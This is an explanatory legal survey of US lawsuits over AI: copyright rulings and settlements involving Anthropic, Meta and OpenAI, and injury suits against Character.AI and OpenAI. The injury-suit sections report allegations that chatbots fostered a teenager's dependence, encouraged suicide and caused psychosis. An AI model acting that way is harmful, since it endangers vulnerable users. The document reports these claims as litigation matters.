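Ross's search engine did not generate text. The first US rulings on training AI systems that do came in June 2025, when two judges in the Northern District of California ruled on book authors' suits against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Meta, which makes the Llama language models. Both companies won on training. But Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over how it had obtained some of its books, and the judge in Meta's case wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

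### Three acts of copying in Bartz

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company built its book collection. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections, Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later became uneasy about training on them for legal reasons. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, whose team bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Both sets of files went into a central library that Anthropic meant to keep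 forever, and its engineers chose books from it to train different models.

Judge Alsup ruled separately on the training, the scanning of bought books and the pirated library. Anthropic had argued that it used the books only for training and that everything else was a step toward that use. If Alsup had agreed, a finding that training was fair use would have excused the downloads too.

Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", because the models learned from the books how to write new text. The authors argued that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true but still ruled the training fair, because the software around Claude kept such passages from reaching users and the authors did not allege that any had got through. His reasoning therefore protects a developer even if its model holds copies, whereas Stability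 won the Getty case because its model held none. But he wrote more than once that the case would be different if authors' work had appeared in Claude's answers.

Scanning was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each printed book, destroyed it and replaced it with one digital file, which it showed to nobody else. Scanning therefore added no copies and only saved space and made the text searchable. Anthropic had wanted Alsup to approve the scanning as part of training, but he declined. This part of the ruling would give less support to a company that also kept the printed books or shared the files outside the company.

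Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and that all four factors went against Anthropic. The downloads replaced purchases "copy for copy", and the company kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so training could not justify keeping them. Its lawyer had agreed at the hearing that a research purpose does not entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they want. Alsup also doubted that any developer could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, even if it immediately used the copy for training and then deleted it. That remark is dictum, because he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule.

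Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment. Alsup granted it for the training and the scanning, denied it for the pirated library, and ordered a trial on the library and the resulting damages.

### A class for the pirated books alone

The trial would have been a small financial risk for Anthropic if the three authors had been the only plaintiffs. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets for each work, instead of proving a loss. The award is normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, but it can be as high as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as low as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The order lists six pirated books by the three authors, so damages at the highest rate would have been $900,000.

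The authors had proposed two classes, one for owners of pirated books and one for owners of books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and used for training. Alsup had already found both the scanning and the training fair, so the second group had nothing left to claim. In July 2025 he certified a class for piracy only, covering books in LibGen and PiLiMi. Those collections came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs, so the lawyers could match files to owners. The main legal issue was also the same for every book, since Anthropic had downloaded the collections whole. A claim that training had hurt sales would have varied from book to book.

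The final list of works had 482,460 entries. Multiplying by the statutory amounts shows what the certification did to the stakes:

| Amount per work | Six books by the three authors | 482,460 works in the class |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $4,500 | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | – | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $180,000 | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $900,000 | $72.4 billion |

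The maximum award was never likely, but wilfulness was a serious issue. Alsup had quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books, and had noted that bad faith would matter to wilfulness. The order put Claude's annual revenue at over $1 billion, and a tenth of the maximum award would have been about seven times that.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for early review of the class certification, and both sides had finished their briefs on that request when they agreed to settle in August 2025. The court had already ruled that training was fair use, so the coming trial would not have addressed the central question. Class certification had also made losing the rest of the case too expensive for Anthropic to risk.

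### What the settlement paid for and what it released

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion and gets nothing back if some owners fail to claim. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so this comes to $3,109 per work, which the order rounds to $3,000. That is about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and about 2 per cent of the maximum. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million and received about $101.6 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That leaves roughly $2,900 per work before other costs, and authors generally share this money with their publishers. Owners had claimed 91 per cent of the works by April 2026.

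The class's claims concerned downloading and keeping books, so the $3,000 is not a price for training on one. Anthropic stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on either collection. It must also destroy the pirated files, except any it has a legal duty to preserve.

The Bartz settlement's release, which lists the claims the plaintiffs give up, covers only the listed works and only conduct before 25 August 2025. It is also limited to what the order calls inputs, meaning the downloading and copying that came before any output. Authors can therefore still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of their book in 2024, or if Anthropic trains on their book without permission in 2027. The Authors Guild contrasted this with the proposed Google Books settlement, which a judge rejected in 2011 partly because it released future claims.

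The release protects Anthropic from more claims over past training than Alsup's ruling did. He ruled before certifying a class, so his decision on training bound only the three authors and their companies. The settlement's definition of inputs includes copying for training, so the owners of all the listed works gave up past training claims that Alsup had never decided against them. The money they received in exchange was for piracy.

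Class members and others filed 54 objections and comments. Some wanted a larger payment, others wanted Anthropic to delete its models or set up a licensing scheme, and one asked the judge to order a trial. Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections. She reasoned that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a verdict of many billions might not have survived because courts have questioned whether such large statutory damages are constitutional. Owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out by the deadline and so kept their right to sue separately.

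Objectors have appealed the approval of the settlement. Such appeals concern whether its terms were fair to the class, so they are very unlikely to produce a ruling on training, although they can delay payment.

### What is left of the training ruling

Alsup's decision survived the settlement, and Anthropic and other developers can cite it, but only as persuasive precedent. Its force depends on how closely a later case matches its facts. The case involved a general-purpose chatbot, and the plaintiffs did not allege that its answers copied their books. Alsup distinguished the Ross ruling because Ross had trained a tool to compete with the service it copied from, and later judges can likewise distinguish his ruling on its facts.

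Alsup's decision on the pirated library is less final than the size of the payment suggests. He had accepted the authors' version of the facts, as a judge must when the other side asks for summary judgment, and the case settled before a jury decided whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully or what it owed. The settlement was large enough to make other companies take seriously his reasoning that a permanent pirated library is not fair use, but it remains the reasoning of one trial judge. Another judge of the same court rejected part of that reasoning two days after Alsup's ruling.

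### Why Meta won in Kadrey

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta in 2023. Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling of 25 June 2025, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, recounts that Meta first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. Meta found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training. After the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta trained on books from LibGen instead. It later added Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries. The downloads included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

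Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education but use Llama to translate, edit emails or write code. But he considered the fourth factor, harm to the market for the original, more important than the first. He described three ways authors might show such harm.

The most direct way for a model to harm the market for books is to give readers the books themselves. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat copyrighted text, and its expert could not get any version to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. The authors' expert did no better and conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

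The Kadrey plaintiffs argued mainly that they had lost licence fees that AI developers might have paid. Chhabria refused to count these fees because he considered the argument circular, an objection Ross later raised before the Third Circuit. Alsup had also refused to count them, so both California judges disagreed with Bibas, who had counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data against Ross.

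The third kind of harm is market dilution, the loss authors suffer when a model helps people produce a flood of competing works, none of them similar enough to infringe. If someone buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human author's, the author loses a sale even though the AI-written book is not a copy of anything. Chhabria thought this argument would often win cases like this one.

The thirteen authors hardly argued dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred briefly to an expert's report, which cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria found this insufficient. Nothing showed that Llama, rather than some other model, could write such books, or that such books competed with a comic memoir by Sarah Silverman or a study of domestic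 violence. The authors did not estimate how many sales they might lose, or how much worse off they were than if Meta had trained Llama without copyrighted books. An expert for Meta found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books.

Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and Chhabria admitted that this complicated matters, since Meta had not ruled out future harm. He held that a defendant with evidence of no harm wins when the plaintiff offers only speculation in reply. He also declined to infer harm. An appeals court had done so in an earlier case, where an online library let people download whole copies of books for free. Here he would have needed several successive inferences, including that Llama could write books and that readers would buy them in place of these thirteen authors' work.

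He therefore ruled for Meta, but acknowledged that the ruling decided little. The authors, he wrote, "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one. His view that training without permission will usually be illegal opens the order and takes up much of it, but it is dictum. The holding is only that these thirteen authors, on this evidence, could not defeat Meta's defence. It applies to no one else because Meta had proposed deciding the individual claims before the question of a class. This spared Meta the cost of class proceedings but left every other author whose book it had used free to sue. Anthropic had made the same trade when it asked Alsup for an early ruling.

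### Where the two judges disagree

Both judges considered the prediction that language models would produce a mass of competing books. Alsup assumed the prediction was right but held that it did not matter. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to more competing works. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original writing, not to protect authors from competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write "is not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

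Whether better evidence would help the next plaintiff depends on which judge's view the court follows. If an author proved a steep fall in sales but the competing books did not copy hers, she would still lose on Alsup's view but would probably win on Chhabria's.

Meta and some law professors took a position close to Alsup's, arguing that only infringing outputs count as market harm. The argument has some appeal, because a new romance novel that copies nobody can lawfully take readers from older ones. Chhabria answered that the Supreme Court's test is whether the new product substitutes for the original, and one novel can substitute for another without copying it. Meta also relied on the case of a games company that copied Sega's code. Chhabria distinguished that case because the company had used the code only to learn how the console worked, while Llama learned from the creative choices in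 the books and writes better as a result.

Chhabria seems to have the better argument about schoolchildren. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and a class of pupils cannot produce millions of books a month. But his own theory is hard to prove. He said the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained models without copyrighted books, so an author has to separate the harm caused by training on those books from the harm AI writing would have caused anyway. The first gap he found in the evidence, whether the model can write books, is probably easier to fill now than it was in 2025, but separating the two kinds of harm is no easier.

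The market dilution theory would also protect authors unevenly. Chhabria thought AI-generated books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected dilution to affect news articles and gardening books more than novels, and memoirs perhaps less, since people read memoirs because of who wrote them. He suggested a non-profit developer working on medical research might win even if its model diluted the market somewhat. A judgment about one kind of book and one developer would therefore be of little help in deciding cases about others.

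The two judges also treated piracy differently, as Ballard Spahr noted in comparing the decisions. Alsup treated the downloads as a separate use from training. Chhabria, citing Alsup's order as contrary authority, held that a court must consider a download in light of its final purpose, so if the training was transformative, the downloading was too. The facts explain only part of the difference. Anthropic had kept books that it decided not to train on, while the authors suing Meta had no evidence that Meta had done so. But under Alsup's dictum, Meta's downloads would be infringing too, and under Chhabria's reasoning, Anthropic might have owed nothing for the pirated books that it did use for training.

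### The claim over file sharing

One claim against Meta is still open. Meta downloaded the pirate collections by torrenting, in which computers exchange small pieces of a file. Under the usual settings, a computer uploads the pieces it already has while it downloads the rest. Copyright law treats uploading as distribution, a separate right from copying. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but it apparently did not stop them during the download. The plaintiffs say that Meta must therefore have passed on some of the files. Meta answers that there is no evidence that the plaintiffs' books were among them.

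Neither side had asked for summary judgment on this claim, and Chhabria found the evidence incomplete. The online case tracker *LLM / Copyright* lists a 25 February 2027 hearing on motions that could decide the claim. A win for the authors would penalise Meta for sharing files but leave the training ruling unchanged.

The claim also postpones any appeal of the training ruling. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit would have the same thin record. It could uphold Chhabria's decision because the authors had no evidence of dilution, without deciding whether dilution counts.

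### Concord v. Anthropic

Two pending cases have fuller records. In one, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of at least 500 songs. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee, who sits on the same court as Alsup and Chhabria, refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics during the suit. According to Claims Journal (2025), she found the request too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm. She did not decide whether the training was lawful.

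Unlike the plaintiffs in Bartz, the publishers are suing over Claude's answers as well as its training. On 23 March 2026 they asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in both ways and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April, arguing that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in the answers (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

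By then the publishers were trying to drop two secondary liability claims, which would have held Anthropic responsible for infringement by its users. Publishers had also filed two related suits. Lee paused all the cases for 90 days and moved the hearing from 15 July to 21 October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026).

Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at the all-day October hearing Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. The publishers argued that Claude can produce work that competes with theirs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026), so the hearing touched on much the same issue as market dilution. Lee did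 not rule. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

On 4 November a judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The decision did not resolve the motions about the 499 songs, and no ruling on them appears in press reports up to early December.

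Lee's questions suggest one way her ruling could be narrow. If she sorts Claude's answers into categories, she may find some lawful and leave others to a jury, and her view of training could depend on what the model does with lyrics in particular. Still, the publishers have asked her directly whether the training was fair use, and she has evidence about outputs that Alsup did not have.

### The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

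The larger case is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar suits were joined before Judge Sidney Stein. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If all of them qualified for statutory damages, the ordinary minimum would be $8.1 billion.

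Both sides moved for summary judgment in September 2026. Microsoft argued that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news was fair use (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The US government supported the defendants, telling Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). On 23 October, the news publishers replied with a 76-page brief disputing fair use for both training and retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles to answer a user's question (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

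Final replies were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Rijo reports that several of the outside briefs attack the market dilution theory, so Chhabria's dictum already matters in the OpenAI suit. On 11 November Hendrix wrote that Stein would soon take up the fair use question. No ruling had been reported by early December.

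The news publishers are better placed than the thirteen authors in Kadrey to argue dilution. Chhabria singled out news as a market that AI text could badly damage, and the publishers can use his June 2025 order as a guide to the evidence he found missing. But Stein does not have to accept the theory, and he could rule on other grounds. One is implied licence, the idea that a publisher's conduct amounted to permission. The publishers deny this. If Stein found such a licence, he would not need to decide whether the copying it covered was fair use.

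Any appeal from Lee's ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit and any appeal from Stein's to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Developers could therefore face different rules on the two coasts until the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case.

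## Garcia v. Character Technologies: an early ruling on chatbot harm, then a settlement

Chatbot makers also face lawsuits over injuries and deaths, which have so far produced less law than the copyright cases. The best known, Garcia v. Character Technologies, settled after one major ruling, on motions to dismiss. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, an app for messaging AI characters, for about ten months. Her complaint alleged that he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a character from a fantasy series, without the maturity to understand that it was not real. His parents noticed that he was withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app.

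Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had once employed both founders and later supplied the company with computing power. She asked the court to treat the chatbot as a defective product. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful. The companies replied that a chatbot is a service and that its output is speech, which the First Amendment protects from many damages claims as well as from censorship. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, so the court also had to consider which companies behind a chatbot can be liable.

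### What the judge let go forward

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother (*Order*, 2025). She let the other claims continue, including those for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

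Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. A mother who blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son lost her product claim for that reason. Conway avoided the problem by separating the app from what its characters wrote. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways for users to report problems or exclude indecent content.

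The line is hard to draw for the characters' human mannerisms, another alleged defect. Garcia complained that they stuttered and used fillers such as "Uhm", which is a design choice but also consists of words. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His criticism goes too far for age checks, which an app can have or lack regardless of what its characters write. Goldman also objected that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. A month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, which weakens that objection.

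One of the rulings Conway relied on was a magistrate judge's recommendation to let a product claim proceed in a suit over the dating app Grindr. Grindr objected, and the parties ended the case before the district judge had adopted the recommendation.

There is a separate dispute over whether strict liability suits chatbots at all. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full consequences of strict liability and may discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. A judge sees the family that was harmed but not the people the system helped. The argument is weaker against Garcia's negligence claims, which would have required her to show that the companies failed to take reasonable care.

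Conway accepted that the companies could rely on their users' right to receive the characters' messages, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage. The companies had compared the app with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought they had not explained why the similarities mattered. She also cited a nonbinding concurring opinion from a 2024 social media case, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the choosing to a language model. Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

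Goldman objected that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real question is whose speech it is. He seems to be right about the definition. But even if the companies had won this point, the suit would not necessarily have ended, because people can be held liable for some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation. A court would still have had to decide how much protection a chatbot's messages to a child deserve.

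Garcia's case against Google depended on the history of the two companies. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to found Character Technologies. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both founders. Conway held that Garcia could pursue Google both as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app, provided computing services tailored to it, and knew from its own employees' research that the model was dangerous. Supplying technology that was already public would not have been enough.

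Goldman worried that this reasoning could make any developer that lets others build on its model strictly liable for what they build. He also noted that Google had not yet had a chance to show what it or Character Technologies had fixed since the early warnings.

Google could not dispute the facts on its motion to dismiss, because Conway had to accept the allegations that the app's design caused Sewell's death and that Google knew about the defects. A trial would have tested both allegations. Causation would probably have been harder to prove, because Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and had attributed his troubles to social media.

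### The refused appeal and the settlement

The companies asked for an interlocutory appeal. A judge can allow one when a debatable legal issue controls the case and an early answer might significantly speed it up (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). FIRE, a free speech group, supported the request and warned that the ruling could otherwise stand for years without review. Two other civil liberties groups backed an immediate appeal in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The family replied that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to advance a negligence and wrongful death case (Mealey's *Family* (2025)).

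Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025 because the suit would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). Her reasoning fits the purpose of such appeals, which is to save time in the case at hand, not to make law for other cases. But her refusal meant that an appeals court could rule on the speech question only if the parties kept litigating to the end.

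A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The companies and the families had reached agreements in principle and asked the courts to pause the cases (MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026)). Garcia's suit therefore never reached summary judgment, where Conway might have returned to the questions she had put off.

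Other plaintiffs can still cite her order as persuasive precedent. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending product law from social media to AI systems, though one trial judge's reading of a complaint is limited evidence for that conclusion.

### What the bankruptcy means for other claims

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company had more than $50 million in debt, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

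The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) sets out a plan to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer would normally get the assets without the old lawsuits, and people with claims against the company would be paid from the sale money, after lenders with security over the assets. Injury and wrongful death claims can still go to trial in an ordinary federal court, though there may be little money left to collect. Any settlement money the company still owes could also be at risk, but the terms are undisclosed, so it is unclear whether it owes any. The notice set an auction for 1 December and a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. No result had been reported by 5 December.

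Bankruptcy does not usually protect other defendants, so future plaintiffs could still sue Google. It has therefore become more important to know whether a supplier of models or computing power is liable, but the settlement ended the case in which a court might have decided this.

State regulators can do more than private plaintiffs during a bankruptcy, which generally does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws but does restrict collecting money. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They did not formally object to the sale but reserved the right to. The court could make safety terms a condition of the sale without deciding whether the app was defective.

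### What changed for minors

Character Technologies made its main changes for children before the settlement and without a court order. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. When Garcia sued that October, the company announced new safety features, including a prompt that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took effect on 25 November.

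The company attributed the ban to news reports and regulators' questions about teenagers' use of chatbots. That September, Garcia (2025) had told a Senate committee that the chatbots built psychiatric profiles of children, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. California had also just passed a law on them, but it did not require a ban. Publicity and the threat of regulation probably mattered more than any legal rule. Conway's ruling may have added to the pressure by making a trial in Garcia's suit more likely, but the timing does not show how much it contributed.

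### The suits against OpenAI

In the next prominent case, Raine v. OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI had designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. It introduced parental controls a month after the suit.

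Raine raises the product and speech questions again, but not the supplier question, because OpenAI built both the model and the app. It also concerns a general-purpose assistant, so a ruling that a companion app with fictional characters is defective would not necessarily apply.

Many more suits followed. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, five from private plaintiffs and eight from states. Four of the private suits came from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that also helped bring the first cases against Character.AI. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two others allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis in people who are now recovering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The organisation expects the suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT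 Product Liability Cases*. Coordination allows one judge to rule once on issues the suits share, but OpenAI can also settle many of them together before any of those rulings reaches an appeals court.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June. Its 83-page complaint, which Stan (2026) describes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts, using the same lawyers and much of the same text. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

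The states' main charge avoids most of the questions Conway left open. A state that sues over misleading safety claims does not have to show that ChatGPT is a product, and it may not have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. These suits are therefore easier to win, but a win might establish only that OpenAI described its safety measures falsely, and the company could then comply by changing what it tells the public. The nine state cases could reach different results, since each rests on its own state's law.

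No suit over harm from a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Some are still at the motion-to-dismiss stage, where Garcia was in May 2025. In September OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In Garcia, Conway had found that releasing Character.AI created a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty to take precautions. The judge in the new case does not have to follow her, and whether a developer could have foreseen the harm is a harder question when a user harms other people.

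### The social media cases went further

The lawyers suing chatbot makers borrowed their approach from suits that accuse social media companies of addicting children. Those suits also target design features, such as endless feeds and weak age checks, rather than the posts users see, because Section 230 generally protects the companies from liability for the posts. In 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted that some of these features could support product claims, and Conway cited that ruling. A California state judge had found the same year that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

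Gonzalez Rogers also refused an early appeal in March 2025, but for a different reason from Conway's. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Denied Prompt Appeal in Schools’ Addiction Suit* (2025), she thought the appeal would "splinter and fragment" litigation that included dozens of state attorneys general and hundreds of individual plaintiffs.

Unlike the chatbot suits, some of these cases have reached juries. Stan put the verdicts at $375 million as of June 2026. Other companies can see from the verdicts what losing a trial can cost, but not which features make an app unlawful. Any appeals could produce precedent on the design theory, which would be the quickest way to get precedent for the chatbot suits too.

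In July 2026 a federal court mostly denied summary judgment in a case that a large group of states had brought against Meta. It scheduled an August trial with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound the judge (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Meta settled with the states that month. The case had passed summary judgment, a stage Garcia never reached, but still settled before a final judgment. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the deal may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI two months later.

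Individual teenagers' suits continue in California's state courts, where lawyers are preparing more bellwether trials, a few representative cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. In September the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Chatbot makers are likely to offer similar evidence to argue that something else caused the harm. A jury that agreed could reject a family's claim without deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

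## Gonzalez v. Google and Google v. Oracle: the Supreme Court decided on another ground

The suits over chatbots and social media addiction depend on separating a product's design from the words that reach its users. In 2023, Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations, gave the Supreme Court a chance to decide where Section 230 draws that line. Two years earlier, in Google v. Oracle, the Court had taken up whether copyright protects the code that programmers use to call other software. The Court answered neither question, though Google came out ahead in both cases.

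### Whether Section 230 covers recommendations

Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 130 people. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Anti-Terrorism Act. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that Congress widened that law in 2016 so that victims could also sue anyone who "aids and abets" an attack by knowingly giving substantial help. The family alleged that YouTube's algorithms had helped ISIS find recruits by recommending its videos to people likely to be interested in them.

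Section 230 prevented the family from suing over the videos themselves. At the hearing on 21 February 2023, their lawyer, Eric Schnapper, told the justices that the claim was about what YouTube did to get people to watch the videos, not about its failure to remove them (official record, reproduced in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He argued that the thumbnails, the small linked pictures that viewers click on, were partly YouTube's own content, since YouTube makes them. He also objected to the "Up next" feature, which sends viewers more videos that they have not asked for.

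Several justices doubted that anyone could draw this line. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that every search engine and news feed has to put some items ahead of others. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the statute's own definitions cover services that pick, choose and organise content. On Schnapper's reading, he said, a service would lose the law's protection by doing what brought it within the law. The US government's lawyer, Malcolm Stewart, took a middle position. He thought people should be able to sue a platform over its own choices about how to present content, although nearly all such suits would fail for other reasons. Kagan replied that this would still create "a world of lawsuits".

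At oral argument in Gonzalez, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI could already write poetry and polemics, and he assumed, for the sake of his question, that Section 230 did not protect such output. Lawyers often quote the remark when they discuss chatbots, but a question from the bench has even less legal force than a dictum.

### How the Twitter case made Section 230 irrelevant

The next day the Court heard Twitter v. Taamneh. The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under the same law and with almost the same allegations. The Ninth Circuit had decided the two cases together. In Gonzalez it ruled mainly that Section 230 barred the claims. In Taamneh, where the trial judge had not considered Section 230, it ruled that the family had adequately alleged aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court was therefore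 reviewing the Section 230 defence in Gonzalez and the aiding-and-abetting claim in Taamneh.

At the Gonzalez hearing, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked Schnapper whether the Court would have to reach Section 230 if he lost the case to be argued the next day. He would not concede the point, and said the family should have a chance to rewrite its complaint to meet whatever test the Court set.

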